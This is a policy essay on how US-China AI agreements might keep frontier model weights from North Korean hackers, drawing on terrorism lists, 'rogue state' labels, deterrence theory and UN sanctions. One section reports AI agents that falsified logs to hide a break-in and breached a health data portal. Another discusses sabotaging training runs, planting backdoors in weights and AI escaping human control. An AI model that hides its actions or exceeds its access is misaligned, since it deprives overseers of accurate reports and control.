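The United States uses its own term, "state sponsor of terrorism," for governments that the secretary of state finds have repeatedly supported acts of international terrorism. The designation restricts a government's access to American arms, aid and sensitive exports, and lets victims sue it in American courts. The United States has designated North Korea twice and removed the designation once, for reasons that have as much to do with diplomacy as with terrorism.

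The United States first listed North Korea as a state sponsor of terrorism on 20 January 1988. Two months earlier, North Korean agents had blown up a Korean Air passenger jet, killing all 115 people on board. The State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2018* gives that bombing as the main reason for the listing.

Twenty years later President George W. Bush began to remove the country from the list. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Certification of Rescission of North Korea's Designation* (2008), certified that North Korea's government had given no recent support to international terrorism. He signed it on 26 June 2008, the day North Korea handed over a declaration of its nuclear programmes. Congress had 45 days to consider the change. A US government fact sheet of June 2008 said that officials would use that time to assess North Korea's cooperation on nuclear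 verification and would "act accordingly". It also called the removal "largely symbolic", because most sanctions would stay.

The waiting period ended in August, but North Korea remained on the list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea* (2009), Washington had proposed intrusive inspections. North Korea rejected them, stopped disabling its plutonium plant at Yongbyon and threatened to restart it. In October the two sides agreed on a more limited inspection system, and on 11 October Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice took the country off the list, although nothing about its support for terrorism had changed since August. Her spokesman, in remarks carried by the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 13 October, 2008*, cited North Korea's recent "cooperation and agreements" and said it had met the legal criteria.

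North Korea then stayed off the list for nine years. In that time, North Korean hackers attacked Sony and, in 2016, stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. If an AI agreement had relied on the American list, its restrictions on North Korea would have lapsed in 2008, when the United States removed the country from the list in exchange for inspections at a plutonium plant.

President Trump announced the second listing on 20 November 2017. The State Department's formal notice, *Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK) Designation* (2017), finds that North Korea "has repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism" but gives no examples. The department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2017* (2018) says that North Korea was implicated in assassinations abroad, and mentions these alongside its nuclear and missile tests and its threats against American cities. The best-known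 victim was Kim Jong Un's half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, who died in February 2017 after he was attacked with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport.

American officials disagreed about whether this was enough. The Southeast Missourian's *US declares North Korea a terror sponsor* reported that some in the State Department had argued that North Korea did not meet the legal standard. The law requires repeated support, and one public assassination is weak evidence of that. Arab News' *Trump declares North Korea state sponsor of terror* reported that officials linked other murders to North Korea, but that the State Department kept the information classified. It also reported that officials saw the listing as a way to press foreign governments and banks that were failing to enforce sanctions. Some of the most important of those banks were Chinese.

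China had little reason to adopt the American listing. In Chinese state media, *Trump designates DPRK as state sponsor of terror* (People's Daily Online, 2017) presented the murder as an American accusation that North Korea denied. China's Foreign Ministry urged all sides to ease tensions and return to talks. To use the list in an agreement, China would have to accept findings that rest partly on secret American evidence and that the US secretary of state can reverse without consulting China. The listing is also about killings, so a government that accepted it in full would still have agreed to nothing about hacking.

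### From "backlash states" to "rogue regimes"

The best-known early statement of the idea of a "rogue state" is "Confronting Backlash States", a 1994 *Foreign Affairs* article by Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser. Lake named Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. He wrote that small cliques ruled these countries by force, felt besieged by the outside world and pursued weapons of mass destruction. He argued that the United States, as the only superpower, had a special responsibility to contain them and perhaps eventually to change them. Officials soon preferred the term "rogue states" to "backlash states".

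The political scientist Robert Litwak, who had worked on Clinton's National Security Council staff, later criticised the "rogue state" category as selective. Syria met much of the description, but Washington did not treat it as a rogue state because it wanted Syria in peace talks with Israel. Cuba hardly met the description and was included largely because of American domestic politics.

In June 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright replaced "rogue states" with "states of concern". The leaders of the two Koreas had just held their first summit, and the United States was easing some of its sanctions on the North. Her department explained that some of the countries had begun to change and that a single label made it harder to treat them separately. The Bush administration went back to "rogue states", and its National Security Strategy of 2002 described them as states that brutalise their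 own people, ignore international law, seek weapons of mass destruction, sponsor terrorism and "hate the United States". A treaty could turn some of these features into tests, such as whether a state has broken an agreement it signed, but China would hardly sign a treaty that included hatred of the United States.

The label "rogue state" has stayed in use for North Korea. Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2017 that "a small group of rogue regimes" was the scourge of the planet, and his National Security Strategy that year called Iran and North Korea rogue states.

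China has objected both to the label "rogue state" and to policies the United States justifies with it. When Bush placed North Korea in an "axis of evil" in January 2002, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China did not favour such language in international relations. Around the same time, Chinese arms control officials argued that missile defences the United States justified by the threat from rogue states were really directed at China. The suspicion had some basis, because a system able to stop a few North Korean missiles might also weaken China's then small nuclear force. More recently, the ministry has routinely accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of applying "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning American law enforced on people and companies abroad. A clause that relied on "rogue states" would invite each of these complaints.

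### Lists that put China beside North Korea

American law does have a more precise category, "foreign adversary". A 2019 executive order allows the commerce secretary to block information technology deals that involve one. In August 2026, the list in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Determination of foreign adversaries*, included China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

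The test for inclusion is a "long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct significantly adverse" to American national security or the safety of Americans. The secretary applies it using American strategy documents and intelligence assessments, and can change the list without notice or public comment. The regulation limits the determination to the order and the rules made under it, so it is not meant as a general finding about these governments.

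The US list of "foreign adversaries" includes China, so a pact between the two countries that used the term would require China to keep frontier models from itself. The United States could propose the same list without China, but Beijing would still have to call Russia an adversary, and it would want to know on what principle the United States had removed China's name.

Another American list has the same problem. The Justice Department restricts transfers of sensitive personal data to countries that the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of countries of concern* identifies as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The Commerce Department's list names one Venezuelan politician instead of the country, so even two departments of the same government define the group differently. These lists work for domestic rules, which need no other country's agreement. They are the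 worst available starting point for a joint rule on North Korea because one of the two parties is on them.

### The "rogue actors" of *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most developed argument that rivals should cooperate against North Korea and terrorists together. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. They use "rogue actors" to mean "terrorist groups and small pariah states".

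They expect the great powers to restrain one another because each could sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Rogue actors are less predictable, so threats may not restrain them, and other states have to limit their capabilities. AI makes this more urgent by helping people without much expertise design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Defenses against both are slow, since a cure takes years to develop and the software in power and water systems can go unrepaired for decades. On this reasoning, every government is better off if rogue actors have neither the weights of powerful models nor the chips to run them.

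Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that China and the United States trust each other. They note that Washington cooperated with both Moscow and Beijing on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons "not from altruism but from self-preservation". After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its poorly guarded weapons material because losing it would have endangered both countries. They suggest that if the United States tracked its AI chips as carefully as enriched uranium, China might do the same.

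The paper's argument is strong for terrorists. Its main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. No government would gain from such a group being better equipped. But the examples and most of the reasoning concern terrorists, and the paper's summary claims only that all nations have an interest in limiting "the AI capabilities of terrorists". The definition adds pariah states to the group without a separate argument for them. The paper names North Korea in a passage about AI systems that escape human control, as a government whose thefts such a system might imitate.

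Unlike a cult, North Korea has territory and a ruling family that wants to survive, so other governments can threaten things it values. It has had nuclear weapons since 2006 and has not used them in war. Threats have not stopped its hackers, probably because each theft is too small to justify a military response. This persistent theft gives other countries a good reason to keep frontier models away from North Korea, but a government can share the fear of terrorists without sharing this concern.

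Whether China shares this concern depends on what the stolen model can do. If a model could help make a dangerous pathogen, an accident or attack in North Korea would threaten China early, since the two countries share a long land border. China's interest in preventing that is at least as strong as America's. Beijing has also voted for UN sanctions against North Korea's nuclear programme, so it sometimes acts against its ally.

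China has mixed interests in whether North Korea steals a model that is good at breaking into financial companies. North Korea's largest known thefts have been from cryptocurrency exchanges, and China bans cryptocurrency trading at home, so it has less to lose from them. The money also helps to sustain North Korea, which China has promised by treaty to defend and whose collapse it wants to avoid. But the laundering runs partly through Chinese brokers and draws American sanctions onto Chinese companies, and a better-armed North Korea may listen to Beijing less. China can address these problems by pressing Pyongyang in private, which would strain the alliance less than signing a clause that calls North Korea a rogue state.

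The word "pariah" has the same weakness as "rogue". It describes how other governments treat a country, and they don't all treat North Korea alike. China is by far North Korea's largest trading partner, and Russia signed a defence pact with it in 2024. The shared interest that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would be easier to put in an agreement if the clause named the dangerous capability and didn't mention pariahs.

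Their proposals for guarding weights are also poorly suited to North Korea. They recommend security good enough to stop "well-resourced terrorist organizations" and employees who would leak a model out of conviction. They consider protection against the most capable states implausible, because it could take years and would drive out Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. In a table of policy options, they prefer a world in which "responsible states" hold the most dangerous weights to one in which rogue states have them as well. North Korea is therefore among the countries that should not get the weights, but the recommended security is meant to stop weaker attackers. The gap may be smaller in practice, because vetting staff and limiting access to the weights would hinder a North Korean posing as a remote employee. These measures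 would do less against a skilled intrusion by a state whose hacking programme, by the sanctions monitors' estimate, approaches those of China and Russia.

### AI agents that "go rogue"

In 2026 "rogue" also became a common word for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that exceed their instructions. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, a *Fortune* headline (August 2026) used the phrase "rogue AI attack." According to VOA, the agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity, and Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Outside experts expect the new US-China channel to handle such incidents.

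An American official who raised "rogue actors" in that dialogue could therefore mean a terrorist cell, North Korea's intelligence service or a program that attacks without being told to. *Superintelligence Strategy* combines two of these senses when it warns that an "unleashed AI could draw on the methods of rogue states". The remedies differ. A developer can shut down its own agent and warn the other government, and it has little reason to deny that the agent was its own. It can't shut down North Korea's hackers, and North Korea denies their work.

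Translating "rogue" into Chinese would make the problem visible. Chinese writers usually render "rogue state" as *liumang guojia*, roughly "hooligan state", and describe an AI system that escapes human control as *shikong*, "out of control". A Chinese text would have to choose between them, so the two governments could end up signing clauses about different dangers. They already have some common ground on *shikong*, since both say that humans should stay in control of AI.

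## Why North Korea is not the kind of rival state these agreements assume

The remaining option is to treat North Korea as an ordinary hostile state. Governments often make agreements with hostile states, as when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles by treaty while each kept thousands of warheads ready to use against the other. A similar agreement on AI would be between rival states, meaning competing powers that have their own frontier AI and could join an agreement.

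These agreements assume that each side has frontier AI to restrain or protect, gains from the other's restraint, and can retaliate in kind if the other breaks the agreement, so that neither benefits from cheating for long.

The United States and China roughly fit this description. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls them "the world's two leading AI powers" and describes the shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come to the best American models. They already retaliate against each other. Washington restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power equipment on security grounds. A Chinese vulnerability database then reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned the model internally. Xiao worries that this cycle could wreck the dialogue. The cycle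 also gives each government something to lose if it breaks a promise to the other.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues group terrorists and pariah states together as "rogue actors" and have a separate theory of how great powers restrain one another. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because neither would survive the retaliation.

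The argument starts with one country racing to build an AI far more capable than anyone else's. If the country loses control of the system, everybody is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everybody else. Both outcomes are bad for its rivals, so they have a reason to disable the project before it finishes. They can use hackers to corrupt a training run, insiders to tamper with the data, or a missile to destroy a datacentre. An underground datacentre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. A government that understands this expects sabotage, so it does not race.

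Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists and needs no treaty, but they recommend formal understandings to keep it stable, such as a promise not to bury datacentres. They also want each side to know what responses to expect. Their example escalation ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on datacentres or power plants to wider hostilities and threats against things unrelated to AI.

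They list the theft of model weights as a form of covert sabotage. That is awkward for an agreement against theft, because in this theory rivals help keep the peace by stealing each other's weights.

The theory is open to doubt even for the United States and China. It depends on each side knowing that the other will act, yet much of the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues favour is hard to recognise. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a developer could mistake an attack for a bug. Still, each country has huge datacentres that the other could threaten to attack.

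### What others could threaten in North Korea

North Korea has no known frontier project to sabotage. If it steals a model, somebody else has already done the training, which is slow and easily disrupted. Its enemies could attack only the stolen file and the machines that run it. The hackers can copy the file to other drives, so wiping one copy would leave the others. The machines would fit in an ordinary building or could be in another country. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to reveal undeclared datacentres, but satellite images would not reveal a few racks of chips.

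Cyberattacks on the country's networks would not hurt it much either. North Korea has little domestic internet infrastructure, and CSIS finds that its hackers compensate by working through networks in China and Russia. An American counterattack on the servers they use could therefore damage Chinese or Russian systems. In early 2022 an American hacker whom North Korean spies had targeted retaliated by repeatedly knocking the country's few public websites offline, working alone from home. The outages evidently did not disable anything North Korea's hackers needed, since that March they stole about $620 million from the Ronin Network, a cryptocurrency system built for a Vietnamese company's online game.

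North Korea does keep one valuable thing online, the money it steals. Investigators recovered about $30 million of the Ronin haul later that year, or roughly 5%. Recovering stolen money is loosely a response in kind, but a government that keeps most of what it takes has little reason to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that a developer could announce, truthfully or not, that its weights contain hidden backdoors that might expose the systems of anyone who runs a stolen copy. This threat suits North Korea better than a threat against datacentres, because it takes effect when the hackers use the model. But the developer's customers would hear the announcement too, and Alibaba's ban on Claude shows how a company may react to the mere report of a backdoor.

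Military strikes are a much less credible response. Estimates put North Korea's arsenal at about 50 nuclear warheads, according to ABC Color's *Xi elude la desnuclearización en su viaje a Pionyang* (2026), and its artillery can reach Seoul. No American president is likely to risk a war on the Korean peninsula over a stolen AI model.

That leaves threats against things unrelated to AI, to which North Korea is vulnerable. *Xi gives North Korea's Kim a lavish welcome in Beijing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 98% of the country's official foreign trade in 2025 was with China. The most effective threat is therefore to cut that trade, and an American negotiator can use it only if China agrees.

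North Korea's hackers could steal weights or corrupt somebody else's training run, attacks that others mostly can't make on North Korea. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave such states out of the standoff. They write that MAIM requires that destabilising AI capabilities "be restricted to rational actors", and they would keep large stocks of chips away from "rogue regimes". But the main problem with North Korea is that its thefts bring in a great deal of money at little cost, so even a perfectly rational government in its position would continue them.

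### The case for making North Korea a party

But North Korea is also a nuclear-armed member of the UN with an AI programme. It set up a state institute for AI research in 2013, and in 2025 Kim Jong Un watched tests of attack drones that used AI and told his armed forces to make the technology a top priority. Its 2024 treaty with Russia, now its second patron, commits the two countries to work together on regulating the internet and AI, according to NK News' *How North Korea could work with Russia to curtail internet*.

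North Korea might also want something from an AI agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI may one day locate every mobile missile launcher a country has. North Korea's small arsenal depends on hiding such launchers, so it has good reason to want limits on American military AI, and it could promise not to steal AI models in return. This is the best argument for including North Korea in negotiations, because agreements between rivals need to benefit both sides. However, the trade is lopsided because the United States would be giving up a way to find nuclear missiles in return for a promise not to steal software.

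North Korea's record in earlier agreements is mixed. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 at the Soviet Union's urging, then took more than six years to accept the inspections the treaty requires. Inspectors soon found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, but suspended that decision one day before it would have taken effect.

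The Agreed Framework of 1994 worked better for a time. North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon for eight years, with international inspectors on site, and the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making weapons. In 2002 Washington accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then the promised reactors were years behind schedule.

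China then hosted the six-party talks with the United States, Russia, Japan and the two Koreas. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons, but it tested one about a year later. It came back to the talks, disabled parts of Yongbyon and blew up the reactor's cooling tower in 2008, the year Washington took it off the terrorism list. It quit the talks in 2009 after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch.

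North Korea kept its promises best when they concerned a particular site that inspectors could watch. The plutonium freeze held, but by the American account North Korea worked on enrichment elsewhere. Theft of model weights is harder to monitor than either, because it requires no reactor that inspectors could seal and no dedicated building. Outsiders could not tell whether North Korea had stopped stealing or was stealing unnoticed. North Korea also denies hacking anyone, so it could sign a promise not to steal models without admitting or changing anything.

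Membership would also give North Korea information. Parties to an AI agreement would probably exchange testing methods and warnings about security failures, so North Korea, the most likely thief, would learn about weaknesses it could exploit. If it later withdrew, as it did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would keep what it had learned.

A separate, smaller promise not to pass models on to anyone else is more realistic for North Korea. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Beijing drops denuclearization talk, Seoul's nuclear-free vision slips further from reach* reports signs that President Trump may settle for something similar on nuclear weapons, stopping their spread without cutting the arsenal North Korea already has. Pyongyang might accept such a promise on AI because it could keep whatever models it has. Outsiders would also have a better chance of detecting a breach, since a sale involves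 a buyer who may talk or get caught.

None of this is close to happening. When Trump repeated in November 2026 that he wanted to meet Kim, Kim gave no public answer and toured nuclear facilities instead. He also said he would treat any attempt to deny North Korea's status as a nuclear state as an open declaration of war, the Los Angeles Times reports. He would probably want recognition of that status as a condition for joining any agreement, and neither Washington nor Beijing has formally given it.

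### What the 1961 treaty commits China to

If North Korea doesn't join the agreement, the agreement depends on what China is willing to do about its ally. China's only mutual defence pact is with North Korea (Daily Sabah, *Xi pledges 'steadfast support' during Kim's 1st state visit to China*). They signed it on 11 July 1961, days after North Korea signed a nearly identical treaty with the Soviet Union.

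The central promise, in Article II, is that if an armed attack by any state or group of states puts one party in a state of war, the other "shall immediately render military and other assistance by all means at its disposal" (quoted in Hiru News, 2026). The treaty has no expiry date. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, contrasts it with the Soviet treaty, which ran for ten years at a time. Hiru News describes the treaty as last renewed in 2021, as other news reports often do, but at most the two governments reaffirmed it that year.

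China's duty under Article II arises only when somebody attacks North Korea. By the Wilson Center's reading, an attack that North Korea started would not trigger it. A theft of model weights doesn't trigger it either. The article doesn't oblige China to defend North Korean hackers against criminal charges or sanctions, or to let them live in Shenyang.

The American response to a theft could trigger the treaty, however. If the United States bombed a building in Pyongyang where hackers kept a stolen model, the bombing would be the first armed attack, because stealing a file is not one, and North Korea could ask China for help. Beijing could reply that one strike does not amount to a state of war. If the United States instead wiped the hackers' computers remotely, North Korea would have a much weaker case for help, because most governments count a cyberattack as an armed attack only if it causes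 damage comparable to a military strike. The treaty therefore leaves Washington free to respond online or in court, but it adds to the danger that North Korea's own forces already pose to any military action.

Article III receives less attention and is closer to the subject of an AI agreement. It bars each party from joining an alliance, a bloc or any action or measure directed against the other. North Korea could argue that a US-China clause written to keep models from Pyongyang is such a measure. Despite Article III, Beijing voted for tougher UN sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017. But those votes cooled the relationship, and Beijing could much more easily defend a clause that didn't mention North Korea. Article IV requires the parties to consult on important international questions of common interest, so Beijing would have reason to tell Pyongyang about such a clause before signing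 it.

### Relations in 2025 and 2026

The chill lasted until 2018, when Kim began meeting Xi before his summits with Trump. The relationship came into question again as Kim sent weapons and troops to Russia for its war in Ukraine. Since 2025 China has worked to win him back. Kim attended a military parade in Beijing that September. Xi went to Pyongyang in June 2026, his first visit in seven years, and called for more military exchanges. On the treaty's 65th anniversary in July, Xi wrote that China's "firm support" for Kim would not change, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Kim exchange congratulations over 65th anniversary of China-DPRK Treaty of Friendship* (2026). On 1 December Kim arrived in Beijing for the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader in 44 years.

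The two governments described the December meeting differently, according to the accounts quoted in The Korea Times' *China must commit to NK denuclearization* (2026). North Korea's state news agency reported a consensus on "jointly defending the sovereignty, security and development interests" of the two countries. In the Chinese account, Xi spoke of safeguarding "respective strategic interests", which leaves each side to look after its own. Beijing promised less in that account, though the difference may be a matter of style, since Xi had written in July of the "common interests of both sides".

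The economic promises were also vague. In ABC News' *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit* (2026), Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, regards economic cooperation as the real test of Chinese support because UN sanctions restrict much of it. Another analyst, Choi Eun-ju, visited Chinese border towns in September and described only a modest increase in trade since the June summit.

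Neither summit in 2026 produced any public mention of North Korea's nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of Trump's May visit had also left out the denuclearisation goal that the White House announced, as ABC Color notes. Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, called the American claim false. China's Foreign Ministry said only that its policy was consistent and stable, which The Dong-Ilbo's *China cannot stay silent on North Korea* (2026) took as a sign that Beijing hadn't abandoned the goal. American officials drafting an AI agreement should expect Beijing to leave anything it says privately about North Korea out of its public account. Such statements would bind China only if both governments published the same text.

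### How China's interests pull a negotiator apart

A Chinese negotiator has to keep the North Korean government stable, avoid creating precedents for coercion and protect China's own AI laboratories. These aims lead to different positions on AI model theft.

Beijing's wish for stability makes public pressure on Pyongyang unattractive. The Chinese scholar Zheng Jiyong, quoted by ABC Color, describes Beijing's approach to the nuclear issue as "stabilise first, denuclearise later". He thinks Beijing fears escalation more than a frozen nuclear arsenal, partly because pressure on North Korea could bring Washington, Tokyo and Seoul closer together. *Has Beijing given up on a nuclear weapon-free Korean peninsula?* (Chen, 2026) reports that pressure would probably only sour relations. Ellen Kim of the Korea Economic Institute of America told The Korea Herald (*Summit shows China more focused on countering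 US influence*) that Beijing also avoids provoking North Korea because Pyongyang's ties with Moscow could weaken Chinese influence.

If China is reluctant to criticise its ally over nuclear weapons, it is unlikely to do so over software stolen from an American company. But Beijing also wants stability, which gives it a reason to want such thefts prevented. If North Korea used a stolen model to help disable a foreign power grid, the attack could cause a military crisis on China's border.

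China also has a more immediate reason, in AI, to dislike coercive precedents. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism", as Xiao recounts. A clause that punished anyone who benefited from "model theft" could lead to penalties on Moonshot before any on North Korea. A careful Chinese negotiator would therefore insist that theft means copying weights, and would reject penalties imposed outside the Security Council, where China has a veto.

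Chinese laboratories need protection from thieves too. The risk is smaller for companies that publish their weights, but they also have unreleased models and training methods. North Korea has hackers based in Shenyang and IT workers who pass as Chinese, so it may find a company in Hangzhou an easier target than one in San Francisco. Nobody has publicly reported that North Korea stole a model from a Chinese laboratory. The need for protection will grow if Chinese developers keep closing the gap with the leading models and publish fewer of their own.

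Suppose Washington proposed to Beijing that each government must stop model thieves working from its territory when the other reports them. Chinese laboratories would benefit, since the United States would have to help when one of them had a model stolen. A Chinese official worried about stability could accept the proposal if the police in Shenyang could quietly send North Korean hackers home, but not if Washington published its requests. An official worried about coercion would ask who decides whether a report is true and what happens if China disagrees.

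China would find it hard to reject the principle, so any disagreement would be about enforcement. In 2021 UN members, including China, endorsed a norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online. UN reports call the norm voluntary. CSIS considers it politically binding, but notes that governments rarely hold anyone to account for breaking it.

China would find it much easier to refuse an agreement that named North Korea. Naming it would anger Pyongyang and set a precedent for blacklists without making any Chinese laboratory safer. The chair's statement from China's World AI Conference in July 2026 listed terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks as dangerous users, but no governments.

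A joint security standard for laboratories would protect Chinese companies without affecting North Korea's stability, so China's main objection would be to American inspectors or to rules that Washington had written alone.

China has acted against North Korea when its conduct threatened China directly. According to The Korea Herald, Beijing used to support denuclearisation openly because North Korea's weapons could lead South Korea and Japan to build their own. A theft from an American company does China no comparable harm and might help it by weakening a competitor. For now, Beijing is likely to give more weight to stability and the fear of coercion than to protecting laboratories. A North Korean theft from a leading Chinese developer could change those priorities faster than American arguments would.

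## Clauses based on status: sanctioned, listed and non-party states

A status-based clause covers a country because of a fact about it, such as being under UN sanctions, appearing on an agreed list or staying out of the agreement. The clause applies to anyone who acts for the country, so working for the government would no longer put North Korean hackers outside the rule. China objects to calling North Korea a rogue state, but it has voted several times for binding UN sanctions on the country, and an agreement on AI model theft could use those sanctions as its test.

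Most existing clauses of this kind forbid governments to sell or give something to the country in question. Clauses on AI models also need to cover theft, so the three sample clauses below apply to weights that reach a country "by any means". They are illustrations, and no government has proposed them.

### Borrowing the Security Council's sanctions

The closest model is Article 6(1) of the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), which bars a government from authorising a transfer of conventional arms that would violate its obligations under Chapter VII measures, "in particular arms embargoes". Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order every member to act against a threat to peace. The treaty names no embargoed country. Officials check each export application against the measures in force at the time, so the prohibition can change with the Council's decisions while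 the treaty stays the same.

North Korea, Iran and Syria voted against the treaty in 2013. China abstained but joined in 2020, so it has already accepted a clause of this type. The United States signed the treaty and later renounced it, mainly because of gun-rights objections at home.

An exact copy of Article 6(1) would do little for AI. It forbids only what the Council has already forbidden, and the Council has never mentioned model weights. A stronger clause would rely on the Council to identify the country and then add its own rule about weights:

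> Each Party shall take reasonable measures to prevent frontier model weights within its jurisdiction from reaching, by any means, a State whose nuclear or missile programmes the Security Council has prohibited under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, or anyone acting for that State.

The phrase about programmes keeps the clause narrow. Many UN sanctions, such as the 2011 arms embargo on Libya, respond to civil wars. A clause that covered every state under UN sanctions would deny models to governments that nobody suspects of stealing them.

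A clause covering "anyone acting for that State" still requires legal attribution. This is manageable for a sale, because the seller can check the customer beforehand. A thief's employer becomes known only afterwards, if at all, so a developer has to guard its weights against all intruders, not only North Korean ones.

### What the UN measures already cover

China would concede less by signing such a clause if existing UN measures already bar governments from passing model weights to North Korea, and several of those measures come close to doing so.

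The best-known clause of this kind is paragraph 11 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321*, which the Council adopted in November 2016 after North Korea's fifth nuclear test. It requires all UN members to suspend scientific and technical cooperation, except medical exchanges, with people or groups that North Korea sponsors or that represent it. The rule would cover a joint AI project with a North Korean state university and any copy of a model's weights that a foreign laboratory provided for the project.

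The exceptions make the rule much weaker for AI than for rocketry. In nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, a UN committee has to approve each project. In all other fields, the government that wants to cooperate has to determine that the work won't contribute to North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes and notify the committee in advance. China could therefore approve a joint project on language models without the committee's consent. Some contact has evidently continued. Hyuk Kim, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, reported in January 2024 that North Korean AI researchers had worked with foreign scholars, including some in China.

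Resolution 2270, from March 2016, bars specialised training of North Koreans in computer simulation and related computer sciences if it could contribute to the nuclear or missile programmes. Its final draft also reaffirmed a ban on technical advice or services related to the use of nuclear, missile and other weapons technology (UN Security Council, 2016). An engineer who helped North Koreans apply a model to missile design would break that ban, whether or not the model was stolen.

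The catch-all provisions are broader because they apply to items that no control list mentions. Paragraph 8 of Resolution 2270 requires governments to withhold from North Korea any item, except food or medicine, that they determine could directly contribute to the operational capabilities of its armed forces. A companion provision covers items that could contribute to its nuclear and missile programmes.

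There is a good case that frontier weights qualify. The Reconnaissance General Bureau is a military intelligence agency, and a model that finds software flaws would directly improve its hacking. The link to missiles is financial. *Enhancing Strategic Alignment in Cyberspace Within the U.S.-South Korea Alliance* (Garcia, 2026) cites the UN experts' last report on North Korea, which estimated that illicit cyber operations funded around 40% of the country's missile and weapons of mass destruction programmes.

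One objection is that traders usually apply the word "item" to goods, though American export law also uses it for software. The larger problem is that each government decides for itself whether an item would strengthen North Korea's armed forces. The United States could decide that a frontier model would, while China could decide that the same model was an office tool.

The UN could settle the point without a new resolution. In paragraph 7 of Resolution 2321, the Security Council told its North Korea committee to adopt a list of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, and to update it every 12 months. The committee could add frontier model weights to that list, but it decides by consensus, so any of the Council's fifteen members could block the addition. Russia, which now has a defence pact with North Korea, would probably do so.

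UN rules on hardware are clearer. Resolution 2397, from December 2017, bans supplying North Korea with machinery and electrical equipment under two chapters of the international customs codes, which include computers and chips. North Korea therefore can't lawfully import the equipment to run a stolen frontier model. The ban would also apply to a courier who carried the weights to Pyongyang on a hard drive, but not to someone who sent the same file over the internet, because customs codes classify goods.

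The furthest-reaching measure is the asset freeze, which has applied to the Reconnaissance General Bureau since the UN Security Council put it on its sanctions list in March 2016. Governments must freeze the assets of every listed body and ensure that nobody on their territory makes "economic resources" available to it. Resolution 2270 defines these as assets of every kind, tangible or intangible, that could be used to obtain funds, goods or services. Read literally, this includes model weights, which are intangible and could be sold. A Chinese broker who passed stolen weights to the bureau would therefore already be breaking a UN rule that China voted for, and China would be obliged to stop him.

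Nobody is known to have applied the asset freeze to an AI model, and its drafters were thinking of bankers and shipping companies. It also barely covers the theft itself, because someone has to make the weights available, and a developer whose network is broken into has not done so. One could argue that a North Korean hacker in Shenyang makes them available when he sends the file to his headquarters, so China has to prevent it. Beijing has never accepted that argument, and it would not cover a hacker working from Pyongyang.

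The UN measures therefore already restrict most ways of giving weights to North Korea's hackers, but they don't require anyone to protect weights from those hackers, as the sample clause would.

### How far China's votes go

All fifteen Security Council members, including China, voted for Resolution 2321 (UN Security Council voting record, 2016). Resolution 2270 and the 2017 sanctions resolutions also passed unanimously. Governments then instruct businesses to comply with these resolutions. After two of the 2017 resolutions, the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore (2017) told shipowners and everyone else operating in Singapore's waters to comply fully.

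A clause that relies on these resolutions would let Beijing tell Pyongyang that China had made no new judgment about North Korea. It would also weaken any objection based on the 1961 treaty, since China voted for the sanctions despite that treaty's Article III.

The sanctions have no expiry date, and lifting them takes a new resolution, which the United States can veto. China and Russia can veto additions, as they did in May 2022 when an American draft would have tightened the sanctions after a series of missile launches. The restrictions have therefore barely changed since December 2017. A clause that used the sanctions only to identify North Korea would be unaffected by this deadlock, but one that used them to define the forbidden goods would depend on a list that predates frontier models.

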